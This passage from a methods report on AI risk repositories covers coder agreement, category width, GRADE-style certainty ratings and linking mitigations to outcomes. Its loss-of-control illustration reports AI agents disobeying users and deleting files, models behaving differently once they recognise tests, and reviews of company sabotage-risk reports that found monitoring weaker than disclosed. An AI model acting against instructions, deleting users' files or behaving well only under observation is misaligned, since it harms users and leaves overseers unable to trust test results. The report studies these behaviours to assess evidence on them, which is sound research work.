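| Incidents and company filings (Allmendinger and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 | one human coder on 100 incidents and 100 passages | kappa of 0.92 and 0.89 |
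| UK annual reports (Jaworski and Sutton) | Gemini 3 Flash | one human coder on 474 passages | overlap of 0.73 for type of mention, 0.33 for risk category |

The MIT risk labels have been checked the least rigorously, even though other researchers build on them. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having a second person code the same material would have reduced the risk of error, and that nobody has tested whether people outside the team can use the taxonomies reliably.

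Rao and colleagues tested this indirectly by having GPT-4o sort the repository's risks into the seven domains. It chose the same domain as the MIT coders 83% of the time. In many of the mismatches, neither side was clearly wrong. One entry covers the risk that AI-generated content spreads false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The MIT coder filed it under discrimination and toxicity, while GPT-4o chose misinformation. Both choices are defensible because the entry contains three risks and the MIT team put each entry in its single most relevant category. Agreement on the 24 subdomains would almost certainly be lower, since there are more ways to differ. The MIT team could reduce these disagreements by splitting entries that contain several risks or allowing a second label.

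Allmendinger and colleagues got much stronger results, probably in part because of their detailed codebook. It has rules for close calls, which the model applies in a fixed order, so a coder who follows them doesn't have to guess what "privacy" means. Exposed personal data belong in subdomain 2.1, an attack on the AI system itself belongs in 2.2 even if data leak as a result, and mass surveillance belongs in 4.1.

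Still, the kappa of 0.92 covers several labels together, such as who suffered the harm and which company was responsible, so it does not measure human agreement on the risk category alone. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed with the first on the category with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90, but the two models come from the same company and used the same codebook, so they may make the same mistakes. The models also had records and news articles to work from. An entry in the MIT repository may be only a few words long, so coders would probably agree less often on those entries.

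For each passage, Jaworski and Sutton calculated an overlap score, rather than a kappa, by dividing the number of labels that the human and the model shared by the number of distinct labels that either had used. If the human chose cybersecurity and the model chose cybersecurity, regulation and reputation, the overlap would be one third, close to the average for risk categories. Jaworski and Sutton attribute much of the gap to the model adding extra labels, many of them valid. They had no second human coder, so it is unknown how much two people's labels would have overlapped. The one annotator also revised the labels after comparing them with the model's output, which may have moved them closer to the model's.

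Rare labels are a particular problem because a high rate of agreement can hide errors. The model marked 40 of the 474 passages as describing harm that AI had already caused, and all 40 were wrong. The human and the model still agreed on 92% of the passages, because neither applied the label to the rest, but kappa would be zero. Jaworski and Sutton sensibly checked every passage in the full collection that had the label.

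The MIT group relies on human review for several of its other labels. An author reviewed each category a model suggested for a mitigation, and in *Unmitigated?*, the study of large companies' AI disclosures, people checked every decision about whether a company had acknowledged a risk. This review protects well against obvious mistakes, but it is a poor measure of reliability because a reviewer who sees a plausible answer first may accept a label they wouldn't have chosen.

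The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, which describes the severity ratings in its AI Incident Tracker, reports that the group's language-model classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The group has not yet published the supporting article, and without the figures, readers can't tell whether both kappas are high, such as 0.9, or low, such as 0.4.

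Two outside coders could properly test the MIT risk labels by labeling up to 20 entries from each of the 24 subdomains without seeing the existing labels. At two minutes an entry, the maximum of 480 entries would take each coder 16 hours. Sampling from every subdomain would keep agreement on the common ones from hiding disagreement on the rare ones.

### How the width of categories changes the answer

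Even perfectly consistent coders can produce very different findings if some use broader categories than others. Allmendinger and colleagues show how large the difference can be, using 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They checked whether each company had told investors about the type of risk involved. They counted an incident as missed if the company had not disclosed that type of risk by the time of the incident, in its next regular filing, or in a separate report of the incident.

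They then repeated the comparison with broader categories. "System failures" below means errors and breakdowns in AI systems and successful attacks on them. "Social system harms" means damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

| What counts as disclosing the risk | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
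| the same one of 24 subdomains | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| the same one of 7 domains | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

With the 24 subdomains, a journalist could write that companies had failed to disclose the risk behind half of these incidents. With the loosest standard, the share would be about a quarter, even though the incidents and filings are the same.

Social system harms change the most because the seven domains combine them with risks that companies often mention. The misinformation domain, for example, covers both false answers from a chatbot and damage to the whole information ecosystem, so a company that warns investors its chatbot may be inaccurate is counted as disclosing both. Allmendinger and colleagues reasonably conclude that the 24 subdomains are the coarsest of these levels that keeps such harms separate.

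Matching incidents to disclosures by the 24 subdomains may still give companies too much credit. The researchers checked 94 incidents they had counted as disclosed, and in 89 the matching passage described the kind of harm that occurred. But almost half of the matches relied on a general statement. For example, Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosure of the risk behind false answers from its Bing chatbot. A company can therefore reduce its number of missed incidents by adding one vague sentence, so the fall in missed incidents from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026 is hard to interpret. With a stricter standard, the overall share of missed incidents would be above 50%.

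At every width, companies disclose system failures more often than social system harms. The gap shrinks from 65 percentage points to 25 and then to 13, so a policymaker can rely on its direction much more than on its size. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that the reason is financial, because SEC rules require companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, and harm to society at large seldom leads to a lawsuit or a fine. However, they observed only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost the companies.

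The same problem affects *Unmitigated?*, which also uses the 24 subdomains. "Weapons and cyberattacks" is one of the five risks that companies acknowledge most often, and experts rated it among the most severe. This overlap may not be reassuring, because the subdomain covers both malware and biological weapons, and many of the companies may have had only ordinary hacking in mind. Jaworski and Sutton separate cybersecurity from national security. In 2025, 26% of the UK reports mentioned AI as a cybersecurity risk and 3% as a national security risk.

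A maintainer can guard against this by storing the narrowest label that coders can apply reliably. Users can combine narrow labels to see whether a finding holds, but they can't split a broad one without going back to the source documents.

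## Rating the certainty of evidence about a risk

Consistent labels let a user find every record about manipulation or self-harm, but they don't show which of those harms are well established. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, leaving that to future research. Anyone who does this will first need to know how far to trust the evidence. According to *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, a review of how researchers judge cause and effect, GRADE is the most widely adopted method for this in medicine. It has four levels, from high to very low.

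### Turning a record into a question

Raters can't rate the certainty of a record such as "Privacy risks", because it makes no claim that evidence could support or contradict. They first have to rewrite it as a question. Medical reviewers use a format called PICO, which stands for population, intervention, comparison and outcome. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025), the first of seven articles on the essentials of GRADE, explains the format. PICO also suits AI risks if raters treat contact with an AI system as the intervention. For example, does a conversation with an AI that argues for a policy make UK adults agree with the policy more than one on a neutral topic does?

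Questions about how often a harm happens need a different format. Mengesha and colleagues adapted PICO into SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe). A SORT question has the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The question can be too narrow. For example, one about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help would fully match few incidents but partially match many, such as cases involving adults. A high ratio of partial to full matches suggests that the analyst should widen the question.

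Most records need ratings for more than one question. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* calls for a separate rating for each outcome that matters to a decision. A single rating for "AI manipulation" would be misleading if researchers had carefully measured its effect on opinions but had hardly measured its effect on votes.

Raters also choose whether to rate their certainty that there is any effect or that the effect is big enough to matter. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of corticosteroids for pneumonia, which prevented an estimated 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 52. The interval excludes zero, so it gives no reason to doubt that there is a benefit. But if raters decide that only 10 or more prevented deaths would matter, the interval spans that threshold and they lower the rating. If they set the threshold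 at 5, the whole interval is above it and they don't lower the rating. Teams should therefore set the threshold before they see the results.

### GRADE step by step

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and that from other studies starts at low. Random assignment makes the groups alike except for the intervention. Without it, people who confide in chatbots may already differ from those who don't, for example by being lonelier, and statistical adjustment may not remove the difference. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes that some researchers dispute these starting levels.

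Raters then consider five reasons to lower the rating. Each can lower it by one level, or by two if the problem is serious. The AI examples below are invented.

| Reason to lower | What raters look for | Example for an AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | flaws that could push a study's result in one direction | a company grades its own chatbot's replies |
| Inconsistency | results that differ between studies without a good explanation | an attack works on half of the models and fails on the rest |
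| Indirectness | a mismatch between what was studied and the question | the test used a model that the company has since replaced |
| Imprecision | a confidence interval that crosses the chosen threshold | researchers tried an attack only 20 times |
| Publication bias | studies missing because of what they found | a company publishes only the tests that its model passed |

One flawed study doesn't automatically lower the rating. In *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), raters first classify each study as having a low or high risk of bias. Raters usually lower the rating if the high-risk studies carry most of the weight (the suggested thresholds are more than 55% or 65%). If the low-risk studies carry enough weight, raters compare the two groups and use all the studies if the results agree, or only the low-risk studies if they differ. In a review of corticosteroids and time in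 hospital, treated patients went home one day earlier in the low-risk trials and 4.4 days earlier in the high-risk trials. The reviewers used the one-day figure and did not lower the rating.

Publication bias is harder to detect, because raters have to guess at studies they can't see. Guyatt and colleagues describe 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which judged 38 of them positive. Journals published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they had been positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, although the FDA had judged only 51% of all the registered trials positive. Guyatt and colleagues advise raters to suspect publication bias when all the available studies are small and industry funded most of them.

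*Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists three reasons to raise a rating, which mainly apply to non-randomised studies:

- **A large effect.** If exposure at least doubles or halves the risk, raters consider going up one level, and for a fivefold change, two levels. Babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which would justify one level.
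- **A dose-response gradient.** More exposure goes with more harm.
- **Bias in the opposite direction.** Any remaining differences between the groups would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

Guyatt and colleagues keep only the first two in Core GRADE, and they warn that confounding can produce the second. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but smoking explained the link, since heavy smokers also drank more coffee. A study that found more self-harm among the heaviest chatbot users could mislead in the same way if distress leads people to use chatbots more.

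Finally, reviewers express the rating in standard words. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of medical reviews, uses a scheme in which an intervention "reduces" a risk at high certainty, "probably" reduces it at moderate certainty, and "may" reduce it at low certainty, while at very low certainty the effect is "very uncertain". A repository could adopt these words with almost no effort.

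### Where AI risks fit badly

GRADE works best for harms that researchers can study in randomized experiments, such as being persuaded by a chatbot or relying too much on its advice. Many of the harms in AI risk repositories cannot be studied this way.

Incident databases resemble a medical case series, a collection of patients who all received the same treatment. Because a case series has no untreated patients for comparison, raters almost always rate its evidence about the treatment's effects as very low certainty. Similarly, a hundred reports of self-harm after conversations with chatbots can't establish that chatbots increase self-harm, since people harmed themselves before chatbots existed.

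Guyatt and colleagues make an exception for harms that can happen only to people who received the intervention. A study of more than 97,000 colonoscopies found 0.85 perforated bowels per 1,000 patients. Hardly anyone's bowel perforates spontaneously in a given month, so the study gives high-certainty evidence without a comparison group. Similarly, only people who use an AI agent can have their files deleted by one. For such harms, a repository needs the number of people exposed but no control group.

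An unprecedented AI harm has no studies of its own from which to take a starting level, but raters might use indirect evidence, such as laboratory tests of today's models or accidents with other technologies. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) warn in *Core GRADE 5* that medical guideline panels sometimes mistakenly conclude that there is no evidence in such cases. A panel that finds no trials in children, for example, can use trials in adults and lower the rating for indirectness.

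Evidence about a harm that has not happened yet will usually be rated very low certainty, the same rating given when researchers have studied a harm often but poorly. Policymakers should treat these cases differently, because better studies could soon settle the question for the poorly studied harm, while there may be nothing to study for the other until it happens. A repository should therefore add a note such as "no direct evidence possible yet" to the rating of a harm that has not happened.

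### When a new model replaces the one tested

Medical evidence can also become outdated. Trials in 2020 and 2021 found that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from COVID-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The omicron variant then replaced the viruses in those trials, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised it poorly. Guyatt and colleagues explain that the guideline panel decided the trials, although no less well conducted, had become very indirect evidence about treating current infections, and recommended strongly against the drugs.

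AI models can change as quickly. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's published figures that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired replies in about 60% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm until July 2025. The share fell to about 20% in August and September, after a new model came out, and to about 8% from October, after an update. Someone who relied on the first figure in November would have overestimated the rate more than sevenfold. A rater could not have known in advance that the rate would fall.

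Teams that write guidelines on diabetes technology face the same difficulty with glucose monitors. Guyatt and colleagues write that such teams can exclude studies of obsolete devices, or include them and lower the certainty rating. For AI, excluding studies of old models could leave a review with almost no evidence, so it is usually better to include them and lower the rating.

How much to lower the rating depends on the claim. If several generations of models from different companies have shown an effect, the next generation will probably show it too. A capability is unlikely to disappear, so old evidence that models can do something harmful usually remains good, but old evidence that they can't, or that they refuse to, should count for less with every release. Each rating should list the models tested and the test dates, so that a maintainer can quickly find the ratings that a new release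 affects.

### Three other scales

GRADE was built for the effects of treatments, and other scales suit some kinds of evidence better.

GRADE-CERQual (Confidence in the Evidence from Reviews of Qualitative research) is for rating confidence in findings from interviews and observation. Raters consider the studies' methods, how well the finding fits the data, whether there is enough data, and whether the studies' settings match the question. They then choose one of the same four levels that GRADE uses. An AI team could use GRADE-CERQual for a finding such as "red teamers consider long conversations more realistic than single prompts". The rating measures how well a finding reflects what people do, think or experience, so it can't establish how often a harm happens.

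The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates evidence as limited, medium or robust, and agreement as low, medium or high. Authors combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. They express likelihood on a separate scale, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The confidence scale suits AI risks because it can cover theory, models and observations together. Its weakness is the agreement rating, since experts can agree because they have all read the same few papers.

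Mengesha and colleagues have four tiers for estimates of how much harm AI causes and how many people are exposed to it:

| Tier | Where the estimate comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | direct measurement by an authoritative source | official crash filings |
| 2 | several partial sources combined | a census combined with a survey on scams |
| 3 | experts' plausible range | a panel's estimate |
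| 4 | no estimate | experts' answers span more than a hundredfold range |

Tier 4 is the most useful idea here because a repository that always required a number would hide gaps in the evidence. If experts' estimates run from 10 to 5,000 cases a year, a 500-fold range, the analyst gives no number. Mengesha and colleagues treat this as a finding in its own right, and they could not classify the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

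The tiers are quick to apply, but they mainly record where an estimate came from. Estimates within Tier 2 can differ greatly in quality, and a rater would still need to go through GRADE's five reasons for downgrading evidence to see why.

### The self-harm estimate in detail

Mengesha and colleagues couldn't answer their self-harm question from news reports, so they made a Tier 2 estimate of how many US support-seeking conversations included a reply that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

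The team started with the number of weekly chatbot users in the US, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The team applied that share to users of all chatbots, then multiplied the result by the estimated share of undesired replies.

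| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | tripled |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | up by about two thirds |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | down by almost half |

Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating" because the risk per conversation fell, and they rate their confidence in it as medium. In a simulation that allowed for errors in the estimates, 58.6% of the weight went to this pattern, 9.8% went to a rising risk per conversation, and 31.6% was unclassifiable.

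The fall in the share depends almost entirely on OpenAI's percentages. The team multiplied the total by those percentages to get the number of harmful conversations, so overestimating the number of users by half in both years would not change the shares. OpenAI measured the percentages on conversations chosen to be challenging, so 60% and 33% are probably too high for ordinary conversations. The direction of change is more believable than either figure, provided that other companies' chatbots improved too. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption became more important as OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60%.

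### Why many mentions are weak evidence

More than 75% of the documents in the MIT repository discuss the safety and failures of AI systems, and a similar share discuss socioeconomic and environmental harm. These documents are not necessarily independent evidence, because many authors start from earlier frameworks, as the MIT team did when it built its own taxonomies. The team found some of the documents by following citations, which also point to connections between them.

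A standard formula shows how much these connections matter. Suppose that *n* authors each estimate how serious a risk is, and that the errors of any two authors have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging their estimates is then only as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Three quarters of 74 documents is about 56. If the correlation *r* is 0.1, those 56 documents provide about as much support as 8.6 independent ones. If *r* is 0.5, they provide about as much as two. Nobody has measured *r* for AI risk frameworks, but even a modest correlation removes most of the apparent support.

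Independence wouldn't solve the whole problem, because most frameworks don't estimate anything. They list harms that their authors consider possible, and 56 separate judgements that a harm is possible don't show that it is likely. Repeated mention has some value, since an implausible risk would probably have attracted criticism after dozens of authors had considered it. It can justify looking for evidence, but it shouldn't raise a rating.

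A maintainer can show where documents rely on the same sources by recording which earlier framework, study or incident each document cites for a risk. If 40 of 56 documents trace a risk back to the same two papers, the maintainer should list those papers in the repository and rate the evidence in them.

### What experts can add

Experts can estimate the likelihood and severity of harms even when there is little or no data. The MIT group's *Unmitigated?*, for example, compared the risks that large companies acknowledge with those that experts rated most severe. Such ratings are a better guide to priorities than the number of records, because the experts at least considered severity. But the ratings don't show whether the experts had good evidence.

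*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a more structured approach, developed at the nonprofit SaferAI for cyberattacks. Each scenario is broken into steps, and experts give a best guess and a range for each step. They follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which each expert first answers alone, then sees and discusses the others' answers, and then revises privately. The private rounds limit the influence of the most confident expert. A simulation combines the ranges into an overall estimate.

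Breaking a scenario into steps shows where experts disagree, and outsiders can later compare the predictions with what happened. The method suits harms with a clear sequence of events. Murray and colleagues do not claim that it works for more diffuse harms, such as labour market disruption.

When past events offer little guidance, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends using broad bands for likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude, and writing down the assumptions behind each choice. A band of 0.1% to 1% is less likely to give a false impression of precision than a figure of 0.37%.

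Expert judgement is not a separate kind of evidence in GRADE. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of medical recommendations labelled as expert opinion, which found that most rested on indirect evidence. Anyone surveying experts about AI risk should therefore ask what each answer is based on. If most respondents cite the same laboratory experiment, raters should assess that experiment and give little weight to the number of respondents.

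### Keeping certainty apart from likelihood and severity

A repository needs separate fields for a harm's likelihood, its severity and the certainty of the evidence. For example, a perforated bowel after a colonoscopy is unlikely but serious, and doctors know its frequency with high certainty. With a single "risk level" field, a user couldn't tell whether "low" meant the harm was rare, minor or poorly studied.

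Murray and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying how often someone sets off a chain of events, the probability that the whole chain follows, and the harm that results. Suppose criminals attempt 200 AI-assisted attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If experts put the success rate anywhere from 1% to 20%, the expected cost could be between $2 million and $40 million. Better evidence would narrow that range without necessarily changing the best estimate.

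Low certainty means that the best estimate of a harm could be badly wrong in either direction, not that the harm is unlikely. How a government should act on such an estimate is a separate question.

### Worked illustration: political persuasion

The ratings in this illustration and the next two show how the method works and are not established findings. For persuasion, suppose that a shift of 5 points on a 100-point scale is enough to matter.

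*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants then rated the policy again.

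| Persuader | Shift compared with control | AI's lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

Adding the columns gives about 13 points for the AI's own effect. The debaters chose the issues and had weeks of notice, cash prizes and about eight hours of paid research. The AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much it can write. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

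Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied a more gradual kind of influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). In an experiment with 3,160 participants, a chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Opinions moved by the equivalent of about 1 point, compared with 21 points after one openly persuasive conversation.

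| Question | Start | Lowered for | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one persuasive conversation shift stated opinions by at least 5 points straight afterwards? | high | nothing | high |
| Does covert persuasion over several weeks shift them by less than 5 points? | high | indirectness, one level | moderate |
| Does AI persuasion change how people vote? | high | indirectness, two levels | low |

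The first rating could be too high if participants guessed which answer the researchers wanted. But people who talked to human persuaders could have guessed just as easily, and their opinions moved less. The effect is also well above 5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues tested six models from four companies, so the result does not depend on a single product.

For the second question, the estimate is below the 5-point threshold, so the rating is for how certain we are that the effect is small. This assumes the whole confidence interval is below the threshold too, which is plausible with more than 3,000 people. The experiment covered only one policy, and people may hold weaker views on other subjects.

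Answering the third question requires evidence about votes, and a stated opinion is only a surrogate outcome. The setting also differs because voters can close the window and hear from the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues narrow the gap by showing that AI can affect behaviour, since it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. However, giving to a popular charity is still very different from changing one's vote.

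*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested AI persuasion on 60 UK policy issues and found that telling users the AI intended to persuade them reduced its persuasive effect on every issue, by at least 2 points. The researchers deliberately picked issues on which AI was already known to be persuasive, so these results, too, may not apply to politics in general.

### Worked illustration: chatbots and self-harm

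| Question | Start | Lowered for | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do chatbots sometimes encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it? | high | nothing | high |
| How many conversations a year include such a reply? | high | risk of bias and indirectness, one level each | low |
| Do chatbots increase the number of people who harm themselves? | low | risk of bias, one level | very low |

The first two questions start at high certainty because they need no comparison group, since only a chatbot can give a harmful chatbot reply. A few well-documented conversations are enough for the first question, and both OpenAI's tests and outside safety tests have produced harmful replies.

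The second rating is lower than the medium confidence that Mengesha and colleagues give their estimate. OpenAI judged its own product's replies, which creates a risk of bias. The estimate also assumes that difficult test conversations represent ordinary ones and that ChatGPT represents every chatbot. That last assumption is particularly doubtful for companion chatbots, which many teenagers use and which often agree with their users.

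The evidence on the third question consists of individual cases and lawsuits. A chatbot may well have contributed to some of these deaths, and a court could establish that in a particular case. But the total effect also depends on how many people chatbots talked out of harming themselves, and news reports rarely cover those conversations. A study comparing similar people with and without access to a chatbot could raise the rating, especially if it found at least twice the risk among those with access.

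### Worked illustration: loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people can't easily regain it. This has never happened on a catastrophic scale. The closest to direct evidence are reports of smaller failures, such as those Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected of AI agents disobeying users or deleting their files. These reports support high certainty that today's systems sometimes act against instructions, but they can't show whether a future system would do so on a catastrophic scale. Certainty about the catastrophic risk is therefore rated very low, with a note that no direct evidence is possible yet.

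On the narrower question of whether a particular company's current models pose a low risk of catastrophe, most of the evidence comes from the company, and some of it is secret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on this question with access to nonpublic material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a different claim, that the risk from a model automating research was very low, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it.

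METR's October 2026 review shows how undisclosed evidence can weaken the case for a conclusion. Anthropic had argued in a report that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment (pursuing goals that people did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

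An outsider with only the public version would have had little specific reason to lower the rating for publication bias, which GRADE users would have called "undetected". After METR's review, they should call it "strongly suspected". The likelihood estimate stayed the same, but the evidence behind it looked weaker. A single "risk level" would not have shown this change.

| Reason | Public report only | After METR's review |
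|---|---|---|
| Starting level | low | low |
| Risk of bias | the company assesses its own models | same |
| Indirectness | models may behave differently in tests | same |
| Publication bias | undetected | strongly suspected |
| Certainty that the risk is low | very low | very low |

Indirectness is a serious problem here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic is also temporary. If a model is judged safe mainly because it lacks certain abilities, that judgement lapses once a more capable model appears.

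The table also shows a limitation of GRADE. Non-randomised evidence starts so low on the scale that both columns end at "very low", even though the second rater has important information that the first lacks. A repository should therefore publish the reasons along with the level, and record whether anyone independent has seen the withheld evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, sets a good example by stating that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. This gives outsiders a reason not to assume the worst about every redaction.

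### How consistently raters apply GRADE

Several of these ratings were close calls, and another rater could reasonably put the evidence on voting at very low. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses* (2013), Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues had 25 people independently rate the evidence for 16 medical outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE. Reliability between raters, where 1 is perfect, was about 0.3 for general impressions. With GRADE, it rose to 0.66 among students and 0.72 among members of the GRADE Working Group.

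These figures are encouraging but probably optimistic for AI risks. All the participants had training, several authors helped develop GRADE, and medical trials follow more standard designs than AI studies.

Some of the individual steps are less reliable. Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge that studies have found low agreement between raters who use RoB 2, a leading tool for judging the risk of bias in trials. Review teams also differ on how many serious flaws put a study at high risk of bias, with one team setting the threshold at one, another at two, and a third at three. Guyatt and colleagues consider one or two reasonable and doubt that anyone will ever establish the right number.

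An AI repository team could start with about 20 questions and have two people rate each one independently. They should record each reason separately along with the final level, because two raters can both reach "low" for different reasons. For example, if most of their disagreements are about how far to lower a rating when the evidence comes from an outdated model, the team can write a rule for that case and test it on another 20 questions before rating the rest.

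## Linking mitigations to outcomes

To choose a remedy, a regulator who trusts the evidence for a risk still needs to know what reduces the harm and by how much. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the MIT AI Risk Mitigation Repository as a collection of measures that frameworks propose, and cautions that it doesn't show which measures organisations use or which ones work.

### From 831 proposals to 2,206

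In July 2025, Saeri and colleagues had collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents. A month later, *Explore the Frameworks in the AI Risk Mitigation Database* (Lloyd George, 2025) announced that the team was conducting a systematic review of mitigation frameworks. By November 2026, the repository had 2,206 mitigations from 47 documents.

The growth shows that the team found more documents and that people keep writing lists of measures, not that anyone is managing AI risks better. Saeri and colleagues warn that the number of records in a category needn't reflect its importance or how widely organisations have adopted it. For example, few of the original records concerned aligning models with human goals and values, though the team considers this fundamental to preventing catastrophe.

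For the 2025 version, coders recorded each mitigation's identifier, name and description. They had no field for its effect, even when a source document contained relevant information. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), one of the 13 documents, surveys 76 experts on how effective they believe various measures to be. The MIT team took 28 mitigations from it. The experts' ratings are opinions, so they can't show that any of the 28 works, but a user would want to know that the ratings exist.

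Many records also leave out which risk the measure is for. Saeri and colleagues classified the 13 documents by how they connect mitigations to risks, and adding up the mitigations in each group gives the following totals:

| How the document connects mitigations to risks | Documents | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| explicitly, by naming the risk each measure addresses | 7 | 539 |
| implicitly, by mentioning a risk in the measure's description | 2 | 221 |
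| not at all | 4 | 71 |

The first row is an upper limit, since a document in that group may not name a risk for every measure. An explicit connection can also include very little detail. One framework pairs the control "implement AI alignment validation system" with the risk of an AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. The pairing shows what the control is for, but not how the validation works or what happens if an AI fails it.

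Some measures only produce information. One example, from the UK government's document, is evaluating models for dangerous capabilities. An evaluation reduces risk only if someone acts on the result, for instance by delaying a release. Testing and auditing, monitoring after release, and risk disclosure together account for more than a quarter of the 831 mitigations, and all three also depend on someone acting on the information.

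A standard for describing mitigations would help a repository record such steps. Medicine has had one for treatments since 2014, the Template for Intervention Description and Replication (TIDieR). Its 12 items cover a treatment's name, the reason for using it, the materials, the procedures, who provides it, how, where, when and how much, any tailoring to individuals, any changes during the study, how closely people were meant to follow the plan, and how closely they did.

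The items on whether a measure was carried out as planned are especially useful for AI. If a company has a procedure for shutting down a faulty model but staff never rehearse it, a slow response to an incident is weak evidence against shutdown procedures in general. But a description standard solves only the first part of the problem, because even a complete description of a measure doesn't show whether it works.

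### What a usable link contains

A repository needs six pieces of information to link a mitigation to an outcome. The example below is from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the study of persuasion on UK policy issues. All certainty ratings in this section are illustrative.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | what people did, and who did it | users learn that the AI intends to persuade them |
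| System and setting | the model, its version, the date and the users | conversations on 60 UK policy issues |
| Comparison | what happened without the mitigation | conversations without the notice |
| Outcome | what researchers measured, and when | users' stated opinions |
| Size of effect | the difference, with a confidence interval | persuasive effect at least 2 points smaller on every issue |
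| Certainty | a GRADE level and the reasons for it | moderate, because researchers chose issues on which AI was already persuasive |

The comparison is the field most likely to be empty. Without it, nobody can calculate the size of the effect, and the link supports a much weaker claim. A maintainer can show this by labelling every link as one of three types:

| Type of link | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
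| is said to address | a document that names both the measure and the risk |
| was used after | a dated report that an organisation took the action after an incident |
| was shown to reduce | all six fields, with an effect in the right direction |

A single label such as "mitigates" would hide these differences. The MIT group's AI Risk Navigator, a research prototype, connects its risks, incidents, mitigations, governance documents and expert assessments through a shared structure. This helps readers find related material, but a shared category shows only that a risk and a mitigation concern the same subject.

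Company reports often lack even the first type of link. *Unmitigated?* describes version 2.0, released in May 2026, of the reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary international scheme. The framework's structured questions cover how an organisation manages AI risk, but not which risks it faces or which mitigation addresses each one, so a company could complete a report without naming any risks. *Unmitigated?* recommends requiring companies to link risks to mitigations, and notes that they already have lists of controls to report against. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, requires a written reason for including or excluding each control.

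A requirement like this would produce many more "is said to address" links, which would help outsiders see what a company has overlooked. It wouldn't provide evidence that the mitigations work, because the company would be supplying its own reasons.

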